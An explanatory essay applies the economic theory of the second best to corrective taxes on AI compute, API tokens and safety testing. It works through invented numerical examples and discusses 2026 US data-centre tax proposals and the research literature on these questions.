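# Pricing compute, API access and safety testing to correct harms from AI when other policy levers are fixed

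## Corrective prices and what changes when another lever is fixed

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms other people, set equal to the harm, so that whoever chooses the activity pays for the damage. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in the early twentieth century. Governments have used his argument to defend taxes on carbon, petrol and tobacco. In the last few years, people have also applied it to artificial intelligence. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a debate that began with hypothetical "robot taxes" and now includes a bill in the US Congress, a state tax on data-centre electricity and proposals from the heads of AI companies.

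The textbook argument for such a tax holds only if every other price in the economy already reflects what things cost, or if the government can correct the prices that don't. Where neither is true, a tax equal to the harm can be too high, too low, or worse than no tax at all. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the economic theory of this situation, called the theory of the second best, in a 1956 article. Using their main result to calculate a particular tax requires nothing harder than multiplication.

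### Externalities, wedges and the textbook tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision or the sale. Faivre and Cen give the example of a utility that builds capacity based on its estimate of how much power new data centres will draw. If the data centres draw less, the utility may, with its regulator's approval, recover the money from its other customers. A household that had no say in the decision and uses the same amount of power as before then gets a bigger bill. An example of a beneficial externality is a developer finding a dangerous flaw in its own model and publishing how it found it, which saves other developers work.

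Marginal external damage is the harm to others from one more unit of an activity, measured in money. A tax affects the decision to buy that next unit, and the total harm an industry has done so far is no guide to how much harm the next unit will do. Putting a money value on that harm is often the hardest part of setting the tax. Faivre and Cen doubt that doing so makes sense for some harms, and name loss of privacy and discrimination as poor candidates for taxation.

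Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model costs $4 to run per million tokens (a token is usually a short word or part of one), sells at that price, and does $1 of harm to third parties per million tokens, say through fraud. A customer who values a million tokens at $4.50 will buy them, gaining 50 cents while third parties lose $1, for a net loss of 50 cents. A $1 tax raises the price to $5, so he no longer buys. A customer who values the same tokens at $6 still buys, and should, because $6 is more than the $5 total cost of her purchase, including the harm. Most of the appeal of a corrective tax over a rule about who may use what is that the government doesn't have to find out which customer is which.

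The wedge is what a buyer pays for one more unit minus what that unit costs society. In the example, it is −$1 before the tax ($4 paid, $5 of cost) and zero after it. People buy too much when the wedge is negative and too little when it is positive.

Harm to third parties is only one source of wedges. A seller with market power who charges more than cost creates a positive wedge, as does an ordinary sales tax on a harmless good. Underpricing creates a negative one. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that Ontario Hydro, the province's power company, for years priced electricity at the average cost of its cheap hydroelectric, mid-priced nuclear and expensive coal-fired plants. Power from any new plant cost more than that average, but the company kept building whenever demand exceeded supply at that price, so customers got power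 they would not have bought at what it cost to produce.

Economists use "first best" for the best outcome a government can reach when it can correct every distortion, and "second best" for the best outcome when it must take at least one distortion as given. A fixed lever, which is a policy instrument that the decision-maker cannot change or cannot use at all, keeps the first best out of reach. For example, a state legislature cannot rewrite federal income tax, and a tax authority cannot collect a per-token charge from someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

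### Three prices on AI

Corrective prices for AI can be applied to compute, API tokens and safety testing, among other things, and a different party pays in each case.

Compute is the processing work used to train and run AI, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Some developers rent chips from cloud companies, while others own data centres and pay for the hardware and power directly. A compute tax is a charge on chips, chip-hours, operations or data-centre capacity. The closest thing to one in force may be in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax falls on compute indirectly, because electricity is one of its inputs. The data centre's operator pays the tax first and can try to recover it from the developers who use the chips.

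An API is the paid interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The customer is typically a software firm that has built a product on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. A token tax would be a further charge per million tokens, collected when the developer sells the service. Economists have begun to discuss such a tax seriously. Faivre and Cen point to work in which Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider taxes on tokens, compute and AI services among the ways to raise revenue as economic value shifts from labour to capital.

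Safety testing means the evaluations, adversarial testing, audits and trial releases that measure a model's dangers. When OpenAI or Anthropic tests a new model before release, the company uses staff and computing time, pays outside specialists and delays the release by weeks. The externality here is mostly positive. People who never buy the model are safer because of the testing, so a developer that counts only its own costs and benefits will do too little of it, and the corrective price is a subsidy. Faivre and Cen write that much of the capacity to audit and evaluate AI is underfunded and that an AI tax could pay for it.

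The party that pays a tax may not be the one that bears its cost. A seller that charges exactly what a service costs to run has no margin to absorb the tax, so it passes the whole amount on to the buyer. A seller with a large margin may absorb some of it. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that sellers charge only what the service costs them.

### What Lipsey and Lancaster proved

An economy at its first best satisfies many conditions. The most familiar is that the price of each good equals what one more unit of it costs society. Lipsey and Lancaster proved in 1956 that if something prevents the economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer the best thing to do, even where it is still possible. Many economists had previously assumed that meeting more of the conditions was always an improvement, so a government that could fix four markets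 out of five should fix the four.

Lipsey says the idea came from his work on customs unions, where several economists had been finding the same thing in different settings without seeing how general it was. Lancaster had arrived at it separately while reading Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis*, and produced a proof the same afternoon. Vilfredo Pareto and Samuelson had already remarked that once some conditions for an optimum fail, there is no reason to presume that fulfilling the rest is better. The 1956 article added a general proof and, at the urging of the journal editor Harry Johnson, showed that a scattered literature on tariffs, taxes and nationalised industries was about one problem.

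The theorem removes the presumption that the textbook tax is correct but provides no alternative rule. On its own, it doesn't show whether that tax is wrong by one per cent or has the wrong sign. Finding out requires a way to measure a tax's effects across several markets at once.

### The wedge rule

In any market i, a buyer keeps buying until the last unit is worth just what he pays for it, so the price pᵢ, including tax, measures what one more unit is worth to him. Producing that unit uses resources worth cᵢ and does harm dᵢ to other people. One more unit therefore adds the wedge, wᵢ = pᵢ − cᵢ − dᵢ, to the sum of everyone's gains and losses.

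Now raise a tax somewhere by a small amount. Buyers move around. Sales fall in the taxed market, rise in the markets for substitutes, fall in the markets for things people use alongside the taxed good, and stay put nearly everywhere else. Write Δqᵢ for the change in market i. Each unit gained or lost counts at the wedge in its own market, and the effect on welfare is the total:

ΔW = w₁Δq₁ + w₂Δq₂ + w₃Δq₃ + … = Σ wᵢΔqᵢ

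The sum excludes the tax payment because the treasury gains what buyers lose. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever holds it. If public money is worth more than private money, or a poor household's dollar is worth more than a rich one's, the sum needs another term. For a large tax, one adds up the effects of many small increases, updating the wedge in the taxed market at each step because the tax is part of the price.

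This method is largely due to Arnold Harberger, a Chicago economist who spent much of his career persuading colleagues to estimate the damage from bad prices in dollars. His *Triangles and all that* first covers the efficiency cost of a set of taxes on different goods, then the effect of adding a new tax to those already in place, and then distortions that are not taxes, such as pollution and traffic congestion.

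The theorem follows from the rule. Suppose the government has set the tax in market 1 equal to the damage there, so that w₁ is zero. Suppose also that market 2 has a wedge nobody can remove, and that sales there respond to the tax in market 1. If the government then changes that tax slightly, the first term of the sum is zero, because a small change in sales near the textbook tax causes almost no loss. The second term is not zero, so either raising or lowering the tax slightly must be an improvement, and the textbook tax was not the best available. This argument fails if the wedge in market 2 is zero or if sales there do not respond.

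Lipsey's illustration in the 1956 article is a small country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed world prices. It has a tariff on Z that it cannot change, which makes people buy too little of Z. The wedge rule calls for a tariff on Y, even though this adds another distortion, because it moves some spending to Z. The best tariff on Y equals the tariff on Z multiplied by the share of the spending driven away from Y that goes to Z.

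With the tariff on Z fixed at the same level, the best tariff on Y depends on which goods people use together. If Y is a substitute for both of the other goods, between zero and one dollar moves to Z for each dollar that leaves Y, so the best tariff on Y is positive but lower than the one on Z. If people consume Y together with X, a tariff on Y cuts purchases of both. More than a dollar then moves to Z for each dollar that leaves Y, so the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z. If people consume Y together with Z, a tariff on Y also reduces purchases of Z, and the country should subsidise Y instead.

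Harberger and Lipsey disagree about how many terms of the sum need calculating. A market adds nothing to the sum if it has no wedge or if the policy doesn't change its sales. In a well-known 1971 article, Harberger argued that the remaining markets, those that have a serious distortion and also respond to the policy, are few enough to make the calculation manageable. Lipsey is sceptical. He writes that, as a first approximation, the share of economic activity affected by some distortion is close to 100 per cent, and that whether a policy disturbs only a few markets is a matter for evidence, case by case. He is probably right that wedges are everywhere, but each term is a wedge multiplied by a change in sales, so it is very small when both are small. For a tax on one AI service, the obvious candidates for large terms are rival AI services, the electricity they run on and the labour they replace,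 so the calculation can at least begin with those.

### Two AI services, one out of reach

The simplest case that shows the whole problem has two services. Service A is a model sold through an API, which the government can tax. Service B does much the same job but can't be taxed, perhaps because it is an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run it. Both sell at cost. Each million tokens from A causes damage dA to outsiders, and each million from B causes dB.

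With a tax of t on A, a buyer of A pays the running cost plus t, while society bears the running cost plus dA, so the wedge in A is t − dA. B is untaxed, so its wedge is −dB. Leakage, L, is the number of units of B gained for each unit of A lost. If a tax reduces use of A by ten million tokens and two million of those move to B, then L is 0.2.

Raise the tax a little, so that sales of A fall by one unit. Sales of B rise by L units. By the wedge rule the change in welfare is

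(t − dA) × (−1) + (−dB) × L = dA − t − L × dB

This is positive, and a higher tax is worth having, as long as t is below dA − L × dB. Past that point each further increase does harm. So the best tax on A is

t* = dA − L × dB

which one can read as the damage that a unit of A does, less the damage done by whatever replaces it. With no leakage it is the textbook tax. If the government manages to collect some tax on B, say tB, then only the uncorrected part of B's damage counts, and the formula becomes t* = dA − L × (dB − tB). With tB equal to dB the correction vanishes and the textbook answer returns. The same algebra argues for a low mileage tax on electric cars for as long as petrol cars pay less than the harm they do.

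The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose dA is $1 and dB is $3 per million tokens, perhaps because B lacks filters that A's developer maintains. Suppose also that L is constant and demand is linear, so each dollar of tax reduces A's sales by the same amount, 100 million tokens.

With a leakage of 0.1 and the full textbook tax of $1, A's sales fall by 100 units, which spares outsiders $100 of harm. B's sales rise by 10 units, which costs outsiders $30. Buyers lose too, because each of the 100 units was worth more to them than it cost. This loss ranges from almost nothing for buyers who gave up A at the first cent of tax to nearly a dollar for those who stopped buying only as the tax neared $1, so it averages 50 cents a unit and totals $50. The net gain is 100 − 30 − 50, or $20. The best tax, 70 cents, gives a net gain of $24.50.

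If leakage rises to 0.25, the same $1 tax adds 25 units of B and $75 of harm. The sum is then 100 − 75 − 50, a loss of $25. People are worse off than if the government had done nothing, even though the tax exactly equals the damage and reduces use of the service that causes it.

| Leakage L | Best tax on A, per million tokens | Gain from the best tax | Effect of the full $1 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
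| 0 | $1.00 | $50.00 | gain of $50 |
| 0.10 | $0.70 | $24.50 | gain of $20 |
| 1/6 | $0.50 | $12.50 | none |
| 0.25 | $0.25 | $3.13 | loss of $25 |
| 1/3 | zero | none | loss of $50 |
| 0.50 | subsidy of $0.50 | $12.50 | loss of $100 |

The table has two thresholds. Up to a leakage of 1/6, the full $1 tax does some good, though a smaller one would do more. Between 1/6 and 1/3, a small tax helps but the full tax does harm. Above 1/3, any tax on A does harm and the best policy is to subsidise it, because every three units of A that people give up add more than one unit of B, and one unit of B does as much damage as three of A. The lower threshold is 1/6 because, with linear demand, welfare rises up to the best tax and falls at the same rate beyond it, so a tax of twice the best one leaves welfare the same as no tax. At a leakage of 1/6 the best tax is 50 cents, and $1 is twice that.

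Subsidizing a harmful product is justified only in the fairly special case where leakage multiplied by B's damage exceeds A's damage. If B were half as harmful as A instead of three times as harmful, the best tax would still be 50 cents at a leakage of 1, where every lost user of A goes to B. As long as no more than one unit of B replaces each unit of A, a subsidy can be the best policy only if B, the untaxed service, is more harmful than A. Leakage can also be negative. If customers use B alongside A, perhaps as a cheap local model that sorts requests before passing them on to an expensive one, a tax on A reduces the use of both. With L at −0.1, the best tax on A is $1.30, above the textbook figure.

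The example relies on several simplifying assumptions. It treats L as known, but estimating L requires sales data for both services from before and after a price change, and L may differ between a 5 per cent rise and a 50 per cent one. It also assumes that a million of B's tokens can replace a million of A's, though the two may not do the same amount of work. Every user of A is assumed to do the same damage, which is plainly false of real models, and this problem is worse for a blanket charge on an input such as compute. Finally, the example holds technology fixed. Lipsey lists this among his standing objections to second-best rules in general, because a policy that slightly changes the rate of innovation can, over the years, outweigh all the static gains and losses that such rules take into account.

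### How much of the textbook rule survives

Several economists have tried to show that we can sometimes tell whether a tax is a good idea, even though the right tax in one market depends on every distortion in every other market and nobody can measure them all.

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that the problem disappears where the economy is separable, meaning that what happens in one part has no effect on the distorted part. In the two-service example this means L = 0, and the textbook tax is then correct whatever happens at B. Lipsey accepts the logic. He and Lancaster had assumed an economy in which everything depends on everything else precisely to rule such cases out. But the conditions are strict. Total spending on the good must stay the same when its price changes, so that no money moves to or from other goods, and the good's value to the consumer must not depend on what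 else he consumes. Lipsey knows of few cases, if any, in which anyone has shown separability with data.

A policymaker does not need exact separability, only for L × dB to be small relative to dA. That is unlikely for two chatbots that write the same kind of code. If B is three times as harmful as A, a leakage of only 5 per cent lowers the best tax by 15 per cent. By contrast, the condition very probably holds between API tokens and potatoes. So the reply is a weak defence of the textbook tax where close rivals escape it, but a good reason to leave most of the economy out of the calculation.

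Yew-Kwang Ng replied in a 1977 article by considering a policymaker who knows that there is a distortion somewhere else but doesn't know whether it calls for a higher or a lower tax in the market at hand. Ng called this state informational poverty, and policy made in it "third best". Lipsey (2012) sets out the argument in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*. It assumes that welfare, plotted against the tax, has a single peak and falls more steeply the further the tax is from that peak. It also assumes that the distortion elsewhere is equally likely to have shifted the peak to a higher or a lower tax. A step away from the textbook tax in either direction is then as likely to be away from the peak as towards it. Because the curve steepens with distance, the loss from a wrong step is bigger than the gain from a right one. Any departure therefore does harm on average, and the policymaker should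 keep the textbook tax.

In the two-service example, Ng's rule has an exact form. With linear demand, a policymaker who is unsure about leakage should charge dA minus dB times the *average* of the values that she thinks L might take. If L is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2, the average is zero and she should charge the full $1, as Ng recommends. But if she knows that B competes with A, she also knows that L is positive, and she is no longer in informational poverty. If L is either 0 or 0.3, with equal odds, she should charge 55 cents. Ng accepts that a policymaker with better information should depart from the textbook rule. His argument therefore supports the textbook tax when worries about the rest of the economy are vague, but not when there is an obvious untaxed competitor.

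Lipsey's more basic objection is that Ng starts from an economy at its first best, adds one distortion, and asks whether to depart from the textbook rule. No actual government is in that position. Each starts with the taxes it has inherited, and if it doesn't know whether the best tax is higher or lower than the present one, Ng's reasoning, with the same steepening curve, is a reason to leave the present tax alone, whatever it is. Few governments now tax API tokens, so for most of them this would mean leaving tokens untaxed.

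He supports this with a small model of three goods. If Y carries a 10 per cent tax that cannot be changed, the best tax on Z is about 4.6 per cent. Abolishing any tax on Z of up to 9.6 per cent, as the first-best rule requires, would then make people worse off. If the tax on Y is 100 per cent, abolishing any tax on Z of up to 61 per cent makes people worse off. These thresholds hardly changed when he made Z a much less important good.

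These numbers show that following first-best rules blindly can be costly. They do less to undermine Ng's argument about ignorance, because in this model the policymaker can work out that the best tax on Z is above zero. The status-quo argument is also limited, because it requires the best tax to be as likely to lie below the present one as above it. For the policymaker who thinks L is −0.2 or +0.2, the best tax is either $1.60 or 40 cents. If she starts from no tax, going straight to $1 gains $110 in the first case and loses $10 in the second, for an average gain of $50. She doesn't know the best tax, but her estimates centre on $1 rather than zero because she knows that A does a dollar's worth of harm. The status-quo argument would apply only if she thought the best policy for A was as likely to be a subsidy as a tax. At the end of a journal symposium on the subject, Lipsey and Ng agreed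 that both theories are formally correct but still differed over where Ng's applies. Lipsey held that it works only from a starting point at which the first-best rule, such as a pollution tax equal to the marginal damage, is already in place.

They also disagree about whether the curve keeps getting steeper. Lipsey points out that a tax on one good cannot reduce a whole country's welfare to zero, because once it has ended all sales, it can do no further damage. The curve must therefore flatten eventually, and where it does, Ng's comparison of gains and losses can reverse. In Lipsey's calculations the curve flattens only at high tax rates, from about 68 per cent upwards, and he concedes that this may often be too high to matter. It might matter more for AI than he supposed, because a tax of $1 per million tokens on a cheap model that sells for $1 per million is a 100 per cent tax.

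Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, note that governments often apply several policies to a single environmental problem, while economists tend to compare instruments one against another. They argue that under fairly broad circumstances a combination of instruments can be the best choice in a second-best world. They have in mind cases where several markets fail and the government can correct only some of the failures at a time, and cases where an outside constraint, often a political one, cannot be changed.

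The two-service example shows why a second instrument can help. Safety testing of B can make a tax on A work better, because users who switch to B then do less damage. With B untaxable and leakage at 0.25, the best tax on A was 25 cents and gained about $3. If publicly funded testing finds enough faults, and gets them fixed, to halve B's damage to $1.50, the best tax on A rises to about 63 cents and gains nearly $20. The full $1 tax, which lost $25 without the testing, now gains $12.50.

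More instruments are not always better, and Bennear and Stavins say their argument does not justify every combination that governments use. In the example, testing is worth paying for if it costs less than the sum of the harm it prevents among people who were using B anyway and the roughly $16 it adds to the value of the tax.

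## A compute tax that charges every use the same rate

In the two-service example, every million tokens from service A did the same damage, but the damage from compute depends on how it is used. The same chips can train a frontier model (one at the limit of what developers can build) one week, test it for dangerous behaviour the next, and forecast the weather the week after. A tax authority that measures chip-hours, or a data centre's revenue, gets the same reading each time. In this case the government can choose how much to charge for compute, but the fixed lever is that it must charge every use the same rate.

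### The proposals of 2026

Compute taxes entered mainstream American politics in 2026. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the *Wall Street Journal* that only a small circle of people had been discussing the idea six months earlier. The economist Brian Albrecht quotes him in an essay against the tax, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Albrecht also quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, supports the tax as a way to raise revenue. According to PYMNTS, he told the *Journal* that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they generate, and that any new revenue should go directly to ordinary people.

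The aims of slowing AI and raising money conflict. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

The most developed proposal in Congress comes from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. It began in August as a white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would charge data-centre operators a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts. Wyden has since released a draft bill with three other senators, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Wyden is due to chair the committee from 2027, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centres that serve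 hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud businesses, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed 10 per cent.

Other politicians would measure compute differently. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would tax large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, and one from Representative Greg Casar that would tax tokens at a rate that depends on the unemployment rate. Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* reports that Senator Warren wants a tax on data centres' energy use that rises with their size. Virginia's electricity tax makes data-centre equipment more expensive to run, but TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains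 that lawmakers kept the sales-tax exemption that makes the equipment cheaper to buy.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, sort these taxes by whether they fall on a stock or a flow. A charge on owning chips or data centres is a tax on capital. A charge on the text or images that AI produces works like a sales tax if only final consumers pay it.

Wyden's tax falls between the two. It taxes receipts, which are a flow, but a company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre has no receipts from that data centre. For operators with more than, say, $25 billion of data-centre assets, the white paper therefore proposes calculating minimum receipts from costs. The calculation would include part of the cost of buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup. Such a company would owe more tax if it owned more chips,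 even if it earned nothing extra from them.

None of these tax bases depends on what the compute is used for. This hardly matters for some of the harms that the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff list. A data centre makes the same noise and puts the same strain on local water supplies whether its chips are training a chatbot or modelling a protein. But the use matters a great deal for harm that comes from what AI systems do.

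### The case against taxing inputs

The main theoretical objection is a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug company can screen a batch of compounds with either $80 of compute or $100 of laboratory work, with the same result. With no tax, it uses compute. A 50 per cent compute tax raises the cost of compute to $120, so the company switches to the laboratory. The treasury collects nothing, and the economy uses $100 of resources on an $80 job. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without affecting how the company makes it.

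Diamond and Mirrlees showed more generally that a government free to tax final goods as it likes should raise its revenue from those taxes and avoid distorting firms' choice of inputs, even if it also wants to redistribute income.

Albrecht considers this probably the most important result in the theory of taxation, and he expects compute to become the main input of the modern economy. Drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection, medical imaging and logistics already use compute, and a tax on it would make them all more expensive. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo raised the same objection in comments to the *Wall Street Journal*.

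*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would hold back productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects American labour productivity to grow by 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, while in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3 per cent. ITIF expects AI to provide much of any recovery, and says more expensive compute would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting it.

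It gives no estimate of how much adoption a given tax would prevent, and the effect may be modest at the rates now under discussion. If operators passed on the tax in full, a 3 per cent rate would raise the price of a service with compute as a third of its costs by 1 per cent. A 50 per cent rate would raise the price by about 17 per cent, and the objection would then be serious.

Even a low tax on receipts can take a large share of profits. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that a low single-digit rate could push the total tax on data centres above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the United States. An operator with a 6 per cent profit margin would lose half its profit to a 3 per cent tax on receipts, unless it could raise its prices.

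Chips and data centres are also capital, and economists have a separate argument against taxing capital. Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986) found that the best long-run tax on the return to capital is zero, because such a tax compounds. Suppose savings earn 5 per cent a year and the government takes two-fifths of that return, leaving 3 per cent. If the saver spends the money after ten years, the effect is the same as a 21 per cent tax on what she buys. After thirty years it equals a 78 per cent tax, and after fifty years a 162 per cent tax.

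A consumption tax with a constant rate raises money without penalising people for delaying their spending. Albrecht adds that when investors can easily move their capital elsewhere, workers pay much of a capital tax through lower wages.

Korinek and Lockwood apply both results to AI but think the best tax depends on how far AI has changed the economy. In what they call stage 1, machines do a growing share of the work while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes then raise less and less revenue, and consumption taxes should replace them. A compute tax at this stage discourages investment, so they regard it as a fallback for governments that cannot tax consumption enough.

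In stage 2, autonomous AI systems own most of the capital and put most of their output into further growth or their own purposes. Little of that output reaches human consumers, so a consumption tax misses most of it. Compute is these systems' main asset, and taxing it becomes one of the few ways for people to get a share of the output.

Korinek and Lockwood treat the stage 2 tax as a harvesting problem. In their model people live entirely on the revenue, so a higher tax lets them consume more now but slows the growth of the capital they will tax later. In the simplest version the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. It depends on neither the AI's goals nor its productivity. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate is higher when the AI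 sector is growing fast, about 11 per cent in their example.

Albrecht also points out that compute may have beneficial externalities. A chipmaker that learns by producing may make chips cheaper for later buyers, and a general-purpose technology leads to inventions that its producers never thought of and cannot charge for. If such benefits outweigh the harms, the theory of corrective taxes implies that governments should subsidise compute. But he acknowledges that the learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case it isn't an externality, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in general because people can assert whichever sign they like. He claims only that it is far from obvious that the corrective tax should be positive.

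### What these results assume

The theorems on inputs and capital are about how to raise money. They assume that production harms nobody, or that another charge already makes those who cause the harm pay for it. They also assume that the government has a full set of other taxes. For the theorem on inputs, this means the government can tax each final good at its own rate and tax away any profit beyond what firms need to stay in business.

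Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they study taxation only as a way to raise revenue, not as a way to steer behaviour, including against social harms and existential risk from AI, though their list of standard lessons for today's economy includes taxing negative externalities. They also describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which the theorem on inputs fails for a different reason. When redistributing income is costly, discouraging technology that replaces workers can be worth some lost efficiency.

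So even if the case against a compute tax is entirely right, it only argues against using the tax to raise revenue. One part also applies to corrective taxes, which is that a government should charge for the harm itself, if it can, instead of taxing compute. A company whose model helps thieves empty bank accounts could then pay the victims, while the weather forecasters would pay nothing.

But direct charges do not fully cover some harms. Victims often cannot trace a fraud to a particular model, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Where much of the harm is left uncovered, a tax on compute may be the only charge that applies to the activity, and the government must then choose a rate knowing that harmless users will pay it too.

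### The best single rate

Diamond also answered this question in a 1973 article on imperfect corrective pricing. He considered a good whose users do different amounts of harm to other people, and a government that has to charge them all the same tax. The best single tax is an average of the harm each user does, weighted by how strongly that user responds to the price.

The wedge rule gives the same result. Suppose that use i of compute does damage dᵢ per unit, and that its users cut back by sᵢ units for each dollar of tax. If compute sells at cost, a tax of t makes the wedge in use i equal to t − dᵢ. Raising the tax slightly then changes welfare, per dollar of increase, by

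ΔW = Σ (t − dᵢ) × (−sᵢ) = Σ sᵢ(dᵢ − t)

Further increases are worthwhile until this reaches zero, which happens at

t* = Σ sᵢdᵢ ÷ Σ sᵢ

However harmful a use is, it has no weight in setting the tax rate if its users would pay the tax without changing what they do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compute has three uses. Frontier training does $4 of damage per unit, and its users cut back by one unit for each dollar of tax. Safety research does $2 of good per unit to people who don't pay for it, so its damage is −$2, and its users cut back by two units for each dollar of tax. Everything else does no damage, and its users cut back by one unit. The best uniform tax is (1 × 4 + 2 × (−2) + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, which is zero. A tax set at the plain average of the three damage figures would be 67 cents and would make things slightly worse than no tax.

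A policymaker who looked only at frontier training would charge everyone $4. The table shows the effects of that rate. As in the two-service example, users lose an average of half the tax on each unit they give up.

| Use of compute | Units given up | Harm avoided | Users' loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 4 | $16 | $8 | gain of $8 |
| Safety research | 8 | −$16 | $16 | loss of $32 |
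| Other uses | 4 | none | $8 | loss of $8 |
| All uses | 16 | none | $32 | loss of $32 |

The tax prevents $16 of harm from training, but it also ends safety research worth $16 to outsiders. Outsiders therefore gain nothing overall, and users of all kinds lose $32. Charging the same $4 on training alone would produce a gain of $8, and adding a $2 subsidy for safety research would raise the gain to $12.

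The best uniform rate depends as much on how strongly each use responds to price as on the damage it causes. If training responded three times as strongly, the best uniform tax would be $1.33. If it responded half as strongly, the best policy would be a subsidy of 57 cents on all compute, including frontier training. The weaker response is worth considering because a company racing its rivals with investors' money may hardly react to a higher price, while a university group with a fixed grant has to buy less compute when the price rises.

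This example is unusually unfavourable to the tax because it includes safety research, which benefits outsiders. If every use other than frontier training neither harms nor benefits outsiders, the best uniform tax is always positive, though it may achieve little. When frontier training accounts for a twentieth of the total response to the tax, the best uniform tax is 20 cents, which captures a twentieth of the gain from a $4 tax on training alone. In general, if demand is linear, the share of the possible gain that a uniform tax can capture equals the harmful use's share of the total response.

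Albrecht's spillovers can be entered in the same formula by counting them as negative damages. If every unit of compute gave outsiders an extra dollar of benefit, the best uniform rate in the three-use example would fall from zero to a subsidy of one dollar per unit.

The formula also shows why a tax would barely change the amount of compute in use in a year when chipmakers sold every chip they could make. Buyers would have been willing to pay more, so the tax would come mostly out of the chipmakers' margin. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing such margins for revenue, but warn against treating supply as fixed when it is fixed only in the short run.

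The example assumes that the damage from a unit of training doesn't depend on how much safety research there is. This is harder to defend than its other simplifications, because the purpose of the research is to reduce that damage. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who buy compute for both safety and performance. When all developers are alike, cheaper compute makes AI safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both raises safety more. If safety instead takes up a growing share of compute as models improve, more expensive compute is likely to make AI safer.

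That is the best argument for a uniform tax that the three-use example leaves out. A policymaker who accepted this argument would assign a higher damage to training, because each advance makes the next one harder to keep safe, but she would still prefer to tax training alone.

### When nobody knows which uses will turn out badly

Diamond's formula assumes the damage figures are known. For AI, the large damage figures are guesses, though they may become more accurate with time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a government that gradually learns about the danger.

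Their economy has many sectors, which all start with an old, safe technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, sectors that have not switched are safe. Those that have switched try to go back, but some cannot and continue to do damage. The damage is greater the more the technology has improved, because harmful uses rely on the same abilities as beneficial ones.

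In the paper's illustration, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none will come, so by Bayes' rule the 20 per cent falls to about 13 per cent after ten such years and 8 per cent after twenty.

Waiting therefore has value, so the best policy is to switch gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. With damages of between one and five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows along with the technology, while the long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay loses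 relatively little. When damages are smaller than the sector's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead.

Left alone, firms switch too early, because each counts only the part of the damage that it would bear itself. A separate tax for each sector corrects this exactly. The tax on sector i is

τᵢ = μ × λ × η × (δᵢ − γᵢ) × Q ÷ (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot go back. Society's damage is δᵢ and the firm's share of it is γᵢ, both measured as multiples of Q, the quality of the new technology. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g adds up the damage over all later years. Like the textbook tax, this one equals the expected damage to other people, but it changes as beliefs change.

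With the paper's illustrative values and 2.6 per cent growth, the formula gives rates so different across sectors that no single rate comes close to fitting them all. In the paper's comparison of firms' choices with the best ones, a firm bears the square root of the social damage. A sector with damages equal to its output therefore pays nothing at the start, since the firm already bears the whole damage. A sector with damages of twice its output pays 21 per cent of its output, and one with damages of five times its output pays 99 per cent. At 3.8 per cent growth, the last figure is nearly seven times output, which amounts to a ban.

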